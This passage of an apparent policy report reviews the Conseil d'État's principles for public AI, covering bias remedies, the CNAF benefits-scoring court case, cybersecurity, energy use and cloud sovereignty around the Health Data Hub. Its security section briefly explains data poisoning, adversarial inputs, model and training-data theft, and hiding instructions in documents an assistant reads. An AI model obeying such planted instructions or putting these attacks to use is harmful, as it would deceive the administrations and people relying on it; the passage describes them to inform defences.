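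The first remedy is to assess the risk before using the system. The Conseil d'État wants front-line officials, technical experts and researchers to do this with representatives of users and of groups that suffer discrimination. They can change one variable at a time and see how the result changes. A loan model's result normally depends on the applicant's income, but if it changes with their address, that needs investigating. The administration should update the assessment at each stage, since retraining or wider use can create new risks.

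Designers can also improve the data, for example by filling gaps or adding artificial examples, and then retrain the model. The Conseil d'État prefers this to patching the system afterwards, which can hide a bias or add another. But to check whether the data represent everyone and whether it is discriminating, an administration may have to handle the sensitive information it is most reluctant to hold, such as ethnic origin.

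Another option is to program the algorithm not to disadvantage certain groups, though this may reduce its performance. The programmer still has to choose between conceptions of fairness to specify what counts as a disadvantage.

The remaining remedies are to teach officials who commission, build or use AI about bias, and to make AI design teams more diverse. The Conseil d'État notes that women hold only 15% of technical jobs in the French digital sector. A diverse team may be more likely to notice a problem, but it still needs to measure results for each group.

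AI can also reduce human bias. From 2019 the Swedish municipality of Upplands-Bro tried a robot called Tengai for first-round job interviews, designed to ignore candidates' age, sex and appearance. The municipality decided to keep it. That decision is encouraging, but weak evidence that the robot was fairer than a human interviewer, because a system designed to ignore sex can still be influenced by a proxy for it.

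The third demand, accessibility, applies to the whole service around the model. AI can describe photos to blind people, but a badly designed website can still exclude them. The ombudsman found that an online form for starting a police complaint ended by requiring users to copy characters from an image, which is impossible for people who cannot see it. When the Conseil d'État wrote its study, public bodies that broke the accessibility rules for online services already risked fines of up to €25,000.

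### The family benefits algorithm

The Conseil d'État has since had to consider algorithmic discrimination as a court, in a case about how the national family benefits fund, CNAF, scores claimants to select them for checks. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month. In an English version of the court application, Amnesty International (2024) explains that the closer a score is to 1, the more likely CNAF is to have overpaid the claimant.

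Fifteen organisations, including Amnesty's French branch and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, brought the case in October 2024. They asked the Conseil d'État to annul CNAF's refusal to stop using the algorithm. Ten more had joined by January 2026, among them the trade union CGT and the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief filed for the original claimants on 30 January, has four main arguments:

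- **Automated decision.** Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the claimants say that calculating the score is itself such a decision. They rely on a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice took this view of a credit score. They also cite minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, according to which inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1% of scores.
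- **Disproportion.** The claimants argue that the algorithm works poorly compared with other ways of choosing whom to check, and that CNAF has to prove otherwise.
- **Indirect discrimination.** High scores fall disproportionately on poorer people, single parents (especially women) and foreigners.
- **Direct discrimination.** The formula itself uses family situation and signs of poverty to raise scores. Another brief, available from ANAS, an association of social workers, argues that targeting single-parent families is also direct sex discrimination.

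CNAF replied publicly in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a press kit for the new version of the model introduced in January 2026. CNAF says that inspectors decide whom to check, using the score alongside other information, and that the algorithm selects fewer than 1% of all checks. That figure understates the algorithm's share of checks by inspectors, because the total of 31.5 million checks in 2024 included automatic comparisons of data. The algorithm selected 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out on documents or in person, or roughly 160,000.

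The new model leaves out benefit claimants' nationality, gender, address, online behaviour and previous checks. CNAF kept their economic situation, which it considers unavoidable, and published the code and the weight of each variable. In court, according to quotations in the claimants' brief, CNAF argues that it needs the disputed criteria to calculate benefits anyway. It also argues that random checks, or checks on the largest payments, would put different pressure on some groups.

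The claimants answer that using a criterion to select someone for a check puts that person at a disadvantage, whereas using it to calculate their benefits does not. In one of the new model's two formulas, average benefits above €1,400 a month multiply the odds of a large overpayment by 2.9 relative to the reference group, other things being equal. An income of twice the minimum wage multiplies those odds by 0.4.

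Leaving out sensitive variables does not seem to have removed the disparities. La Quadrature du Net reports that an internal CNAF study from October 2025 covered both the old and new models. It found that single mothers and people from outside the EU were over-represented among the top 5% of scores, although the new model uses neither gender nor nationality. This is what one would expect if other variables were acting as proxies. CNAF disputes the study's reliability, but its own statistics department produced it using data on all claimants in 2024.

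Over-representation still does not prove unlawful discrimination, because indirect discrimination can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Frequent changes in work and family circumstances give people more to declare, and so more chances to make a mistake. If some groups do receive more overpayments, CNAF faces a conflict like the employer's in the hiring example. It can both check every group at the same rate and give everyone with an overpayment the same chance of a check only if a larger share of its checks on the other groups prove unnecessary. Figures on how often checks on each group prove unnecessary would help, but neither the brief nor the press kit has them.

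Before selecting any variables, CNAF decided that its new model would predict overpayments of more than €600 over six months. A household that receives less than €100 a month cannot reach this threshold, so the target shifts attention towards people who depend more on benefits. The Conseil d'État had warned in 2022 that the choice of what to predict can lead to discrimination.

Random selection would give every household the same chance of a check. But if the algorithm works better than chance, inspectors would have to check more households for each overpayment they found. The ethics committee's November 2025 minutes, published by CNAF (2025), describe a debate on random checks as hard to avoid. CNAF already does some random checks, which can also help estimate the algorithm's recall. Checks on high-scoring files can show only its precision, because they reveal nothing about overpayments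 in the files it did not select.

The claimants' case rests on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law, so the judges cannot settle it by weighing the seven principles. La Quadrature du Net reports that in October 2025 the ombudsman sent the court an opinion confirming serious discrimination. The coalition wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. If the judges reject the challenge to the original refusal, the claimants ask them to end the algorithm's use from January 2026 because of the new model.

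The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. In April, CNAF still presented the new model as its tool for targeting checks. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has ruled.

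## Cybersecurity, environmental sustainability and strategic autonomy

The last three principles concern who might attack the system, how much power it uses, and who supplies it. A person receiving a decision from the system rarely sees these aspects of it.

### Attacks, as opposed to accidents

The Conseil d'État defines security (*sûreté*) as preventing attacks on an AI system and dealing with their consequences. It places accidents and ordinary malfunctions under the principle of performance. They happen more or less at random, while an attacker looks for whatever does the most damage.

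AI systems share the weaknesses of all computer systems, and the Conseil d'État describes three more that are specific to AI. One is data poisoning, in which someone alters the examples a model learns from to bias its results, for instance so that it classifies their own case favourably. Administrations should therefore protect the integrity of training data, watch for tampering, and report breaches to the competent authority and sometimes to the public.

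Attackers can also alter a model's input without changing the model itself. Changing a single pixel, which no human would notice, can produce a completely different answer. A few stickers can make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and patterned glasses can make facial recognition identify the wrong person. The Conseil d'État suggests fewer defences against these attacks than against poisoning, mainly more research and more robust models.

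The remaining weakness is theft, where an attacker may reconstruct source code that the administration has not published or recover training data that the model has memorised, including personal or classified information. Designers can add noise to make this harder, but it can make the model less accurate.

The list predates the spread of chatbots but still fits them fairly well. For example, hiding an instruction in a document that an assistant will read is another way of altering an input to deceive a model. Information can also leak without an attack, when staff enter it into a chatbot. In its charter for the administrative courts, the Conseil d'État warns that giving information to a public chatbot is in a sense like publishing it on the internet, because foreign companies host most of these tools and the data are often used for further training. Staff may not use an outside tool even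 to correct the spelling in a public rapporteur's draft opinion after removing the names, because the remaining details could identify someone.

French criminal law already punishes breaking into a data system, changing its data, and obstructing or distorting its operation, and the Conseil d'État saw no need to adapt these offences to AI. It did find a gap in the duty to prevent attacks, because the 1978 data protection law requires appropriate security only for personal data. The danger depends instead on how sensitive the system is and what would happen if it failed. Poisoning a model that controls the pressure in a city's water pipes could do far more harm than poisoning one that uses readers' personal data to recommend library books, even though the water model may use no personal data.

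The draft AI Act partly closed this gap by requiring security measures suited to the risks of each high-risk system, whatever kind of data it used. Suppliers could use a relevant cybersecurity certificate to show compliance. The final Act keeps a cybersecurity requirement for these systems, but legislators postponed it along with the other high-risk obligations. Systems outside the high-risk category still depend on whatever other security rules cover them.

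### Neutral overall, frugal one by one

The Conseil d'État applies environmental sustainability at two levels, one of which is the whole ministry, institution or territory. At this level, it wants public AI to be environmentally neutral, with the gains from some systems offsetting the damage done by others. For example, a ministry might use AI to plan vehicle routes and count the fuel saved against the electricity its other AI systems use.

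For each system, officials should ask whether they need a new model or could use an existing one, and whether a simpler model would do. They should briefly assess the system over its whole life, and carry out a fuller impact study for the most complex models, such as neural networks with very many layers and parameters. The Conseil d'État considers it unacceptable to use a great deal of energy to cut an error rate by a few tenths of a point when the errors have minor consequences. It accepts that a large model may justify the resources needed to build it if many users can later adapt it with few additional resources.

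Electricity use is the main environmental concern, but the Conseil d'État also counts the mining of rare earths and the land taken up by data centres, which can cover tens of hectares. It wants new centres to reuse old sites. Some of the damage can be offset locally. For example, the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris was to supply waste heat equivalent to the needs of 1,000 homes.

The energy figures in the study date from 2022 or earlier, and the Conseil d'État presents them as orders of magnitude. By one estimate, training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took as much electricity as 126 Danish households use in a year. Projections for 2030 varied widely. One had information technology's electricity use doubling by then, while others had digital technology using 20% to 50% of all electricity. There is some reason for caution about such forecasts, since research cited in the study found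 that data centres' energy use grew by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, although their computing power grew much faster.

In 2022 the Conseil d'État worried mostly about the environmental impact of training models, and considered the carbon footprint of any one person's use to be limited. In its 2025 charter it focuses on use, telling court staff that each request has a significant environmental impact and advising them to keep requests few and short and to use an ordinary search engine where that is enough. It also says that a request to a consumer AI system uses ten times as much electricity as a web search, citing the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2024*.

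This comparison is a weak guide because it was already becoming outdated when the charter repeated it, and a single ratio cannot describe both a one-line question to a small model and a long analysis by a large one. The baseline has also changed, since search engines now often generate AI answers themselves. Even if the ratio were exact, a request that replaced ten searches would use no more electricity than they did. The advice to avoid needless requests is still sensible, but a court could not use the ratio to calculate its own environmental footprint.

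Neutrality is harder still to check. The Conseil d'État calls reliable, shared indicators a prerequisite and says they are still being researched. It suggested that the environment agency ADEME, the energy regulator CRE and the grid operator RTE could help define common methods. Without them, a ministry could perhaps meter the electricity in its own server room, but it would depend on suppliers for figures on outside models. It would also have to estimate how much fuel its vehicles would have burned without the AI system, and it would benefit from a high estimate. It is unclear, too, how much saved fuel makes up for a hectare of concrete or a tonne of mined ore. An official claim of neutrality would therefore mean little unless it came with the method and an independent check, which the Conseil d'État also wanted.

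The standards body AFNOR now offers a general framework for frugal AI, meaning AI that uses no more resources than it needs. The charter promises an environmental assessment of every AI system the courts deploy, to measure and reduce its impact, and names the framework as one possible method. Such an assessment is more practical than the 2022 principle because a court can compare two tools without solving the problem of overall neutrality. But the framework is optional, and two administrations using different methods could report different footprints for the same tool. The charter also keeps neutrality as a goal, with no date or threshold.

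The draft AI Act gave administrations little help with environmental sustainability. It left the matter to voluntary commitments in codes of conduct, although the European Parliament had wanted a requirement to assess and reduce environmental damage.

### Choosing dependencies

Strategic autonomy is the state's ability to choose its technological dependencies and to free itself from them. The Conseil d'État dismisses complete independence as an illusion and argues that pursuing it would do more harm than good, since refusing every foreign product would make public services worse. A purely national approach could even reduce France's autonomy in areas where the country is too small to compete alone and only European cooperation would give it a real choice.

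The Conseil d'État therefore pictures concentric circles of trust, in which France would accept more dependence on partners it trusts more, with a special place for other European countries. The Conseil does not consider an alliance enough to justify trust, and thinks it naive to suppose that allies look after their own interests any less in AI than in nuclear matters.

Freedom to choose also requires four resources:

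- **Skills.** Foreign technology companies can pay the best researchers and data specialists far more than the state can. For junior staff, the Conseil d'État found that pay was not the main obstacle to recruitment, and that keeping them was harder.
- **Research.** In 2022 France had excellent institutes but no team as powerful as those at the companies leading the field, such as DeepMind and OpenAI.
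- **Infrastructure.** Europe made only about 10% of the world's semiconductors, and foreign companies largely controlled the cloud, meaning computing power and storage rented over a network. Jean Zay ranked tenth in the world after an upgrade in 2020 but had been slipping since.
- **Data.** A model needs fresh training data throughout its life, so an administration that gets them from a company outside Europe may remain dependent even if it owns the model.

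The PIAF project illustrates both the data problem and the case for choosing which dependencies to accept. French question-answering systems had relied on machine-translated English training data. A state team recruited 700 contributors, who produced 9,500 question-answer pairs from French Wikipedia articles, and trained a model on those pairs. The project reduced reliance on translated data, but the team hosted its annotation platform on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. That seems a reasonable choice, because the material was public and the team could move it elsewhere.

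Under Article 16 of the 2016 Digital Republic Act, French administrations must take care to preserve control of their information systems. The Conseil d'État considered this wording so soft that the duty is largely aspirational. The same article encourages but does not require free software and open formats. The Conseil d'État suggested making open formats the legal rule, without excluding proprietary software. An administration could use a closed format only if no alternative met its essential needs, and would have to submit the choice to DINUM first.

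### Why a server in France may not be enough

Putting servers in France, or at least in Europe, gives some protection against a foreign crisis cutting off a service, but it does not stop a foreign government from ordering the supplier to hand over data. The US Cloud Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data that an American company stores abroad, and US intelligence law gives them another way to obtain data. The Conseil d'État adds that non-American companies may also come under pressure if they have an establishment or business interests in the United States, because the authorities there can threaten them with sanctions.

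For the most sensitive data, the Conseil d'État proposed that administrations admit only bidders wholly subject to EU law. An administration could do this only if it needed complete control of the data because of their sensitivity and value, as in health or matters affecting the nation's fundamental interests. It would also have to be able to rule out the risk that the tender fails for lack of a suitable bid. According to the Conseil d'État, foreign bidders would be excluded because their legal dependence on another state prevents them from giving the necessary guarantees, not because they are foreign.

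This reasoning is persuasive, but "wholly subject to EU law" is a demanding test. If business interests in the United States give the US government power over a company, a French cloud provider with American customers and offices might fail the test too. Taken literally, the rule would favour suppliers that have stayed small or local, which are the least likely to match the performance of the biggest competitors.

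For other contracts, the Conseil d'État wanted clauses that specify how the supplier may reuse the data, let the administration check how it does so, and guarantee that the supplier destroys the data when the work ends. These clauses help against a careless or greedy supplier, but much less against one acting under a foreign court order.

### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub, France's national health data platform, has tested these ideas more than any other French project. The state created it in 2019 to give authorised researchers access to health data, especially the national database of health insurance reimbursements. The records cover almost everyone in France and are pseudonymised, meaning that names and other direct identifiers are removed.

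The Hub's planners chose Microsoft's Azure cloud after a comparison that ended in February 2019. According to the Health Data Hub's *Présentation de l'étude de réversibilité* (2019), OVH, the best-known French candidate, had no graphics processors in the part of its service certified for health data. Researchers need these processors to train AI models. Orange's sovereign service also lacked them, and Outscale, another French company, had neither the processors nor the certificate. Amazon and Google were not certified either.

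The case for Azure also rested on convenience, because the state already had a contract through which it could buy Azure. The planners counted the lack of such a contract against OVH, Amazon and Google. An existing contract saves time, but it isn't evidence that a product is better. The business news site PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that the award without a competitive tender drew sustained criticism.

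Later in 2019 the Health Data Hub estimated that building its platform on OVH instead of Azure would take 12 months rather than six and cost €2.2 million rather than €0.9 million. OVH would then cost about €275,000 less to run every half-year, so it would make up the difference in its fifth half-year of operation, or half a year later with a fifth fewer projects. The Hub also expected worse service from OVH, because its dedicated machines could not add capacity quickly when demand rose, and the many add-ons needed from other companies would make security harder to manage.

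These estimates were the Hub's own and depended on how many projects it would host, but they suggest that the performance argument for Azure applied to the first two or three years. Azure offered a quicker start and smoother service, while OVH would probably have cost less over a longer period.

The main objection concerned American law. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a second arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States. The Hub's data were already inside the EU, on servers in the Netherlands run by Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, but in October 2020 the emergency judge of the Conseil d'État accepted that US authorities might ask Microsoft for some of them. The judge let the contract continue because the platform was useful against covid-19 and the data were pseudonymised, but asked the Hub to strengthen its protections until the risk could be eliminated.

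This was a reasonable interim answer to an emergency claim, but it stayed in place for years. The data protection authority declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of the reach of US law, according to PYMNTS. In January 2022 the Hub withdrew its application to host the national database. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI and digital affairs, later told the Assemblée nationale that the national data were still not in the Hub because it had no sufficiently secure host.

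In 2022 the Conseil d'État cited the debate over the Hub as evidence that performance can justify some dependence on a foreign supplier. Later events weaken that example. Azure may have been the better technical product, but the platform could not do its main job properly without a permanent copy of its main dataset, so any comparison of suppliers should have included the risk that the authorities would refuse to let Azure host the data. American law was one of several obstacles. Many hospitals preferred to keep their data on local servers, and some people feared that private companies would capture the value of data the public had paid for.

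The procurement proposal would probably not have changed the choice in 2019. Health data clearly met the first condition, but no European bidder offered everything the Hub wanted, so the Hub could not have ruled out a failed tender. The second condition protects an administration from ending up with no supplier, but it also lets a buyer exclude European companies by writing requirements that only the largest foreign companies can meet.

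The Hub had at least planned for leaving Azure. It avoided proprietary data formats and estimated that exporting 100 terabytes would cost about €7,000. Leaving was difficult because Azure provided ready-made services, such as managing identities, keys and security logs, that OVH often did not. To change providers, the state therefore needs a suitable alternative as well as open formats.

In April 2026 the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the Hub is called in French, announced that Scaleway, a French cloud company, would replace Microsoft. It had spent two and a half months comparing several suppliers against more than 350 technical requirements. None met all its needs, and it still had to build some security options with Scaleway. The Hub expected to manage its own copy of the main national database between the end of 2026 and early 2027. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether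 the move is complete.

### From a procurement option to a legal duty

French law has since gone further than the Conseil d'État proposed. A 2024 law on securing and regulating the digital space, known as SREN, covers sensitive data in the cloud. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* summarises it as requiring providers with sovereignty guarantees that prevent anyone from transferring or accessing the data from a third country outside the European legal framework. In August 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu issued an order specifying the standard. Private cloud providers must now hold the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification to host the state's most sensitive data, as Boero (2026) reports in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, sets the qualification's requirements.

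According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the certificate that health data hosts already needed requires hosting in the European Economic Area and documented safeguards against access from elsewhere, but not immunity from foreign law. SecNumCloud requires that immunity and also sets strict limits on a provider's shareholders and governance. This addresses the problem the Conseil d'État had identified with relying on the location of servers. It also spares each hospital or ministry from working out which foreign laws might bind a bidder. A qualified provider is not fully independent, since it may still run on American chips.

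According to Mondaq, the SREN law requires the Hub to move to a SecNumCloud-qualified host by the end of 2026. When the Hub chose Scaleway, the company had the health certificate but only a credible plan for obtaining SecNumCloud qualification, according to Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub*. A delay in either the qualification or the migration could make the Hub miss the deadline.

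The choice of suppliers is at least wider than in 2019. *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (Boero, 2026) reports that OVHcloud, formerly OVH, obtained the qualification for a new public cloud service about ten days after the order took effect. A firm legal requirement may help create the supply it depends on, because providers have more reason to invest when they know the state must buy from a qualified provider. The Conseil d'État's proposal gave them less reason to invest because it applied only when suitable bidders already existed.

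In November 2026 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, examined hospitals' data warehouses, which store patient records for research and had received €75 million of public money. It acknowledged progress but regretted that the work on sovereignty was incomplete, according to *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026). The rules do not always require the highest level of sovereignty for hosting these data, so a patient's record may have weaker protection from foreign law in a hospital's warehouse than in the national copy.

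The EU may eventually narrow such differences. Its Cloud and AI Development Act includes a certification scheme inspired by SecNumCloud, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud*. A common scheme would fit the Conseil d'État's concentric circles, because a French ministry could rely on a qualified provider from another member state, and French providers could recover the cost of qualifying across a larger market.
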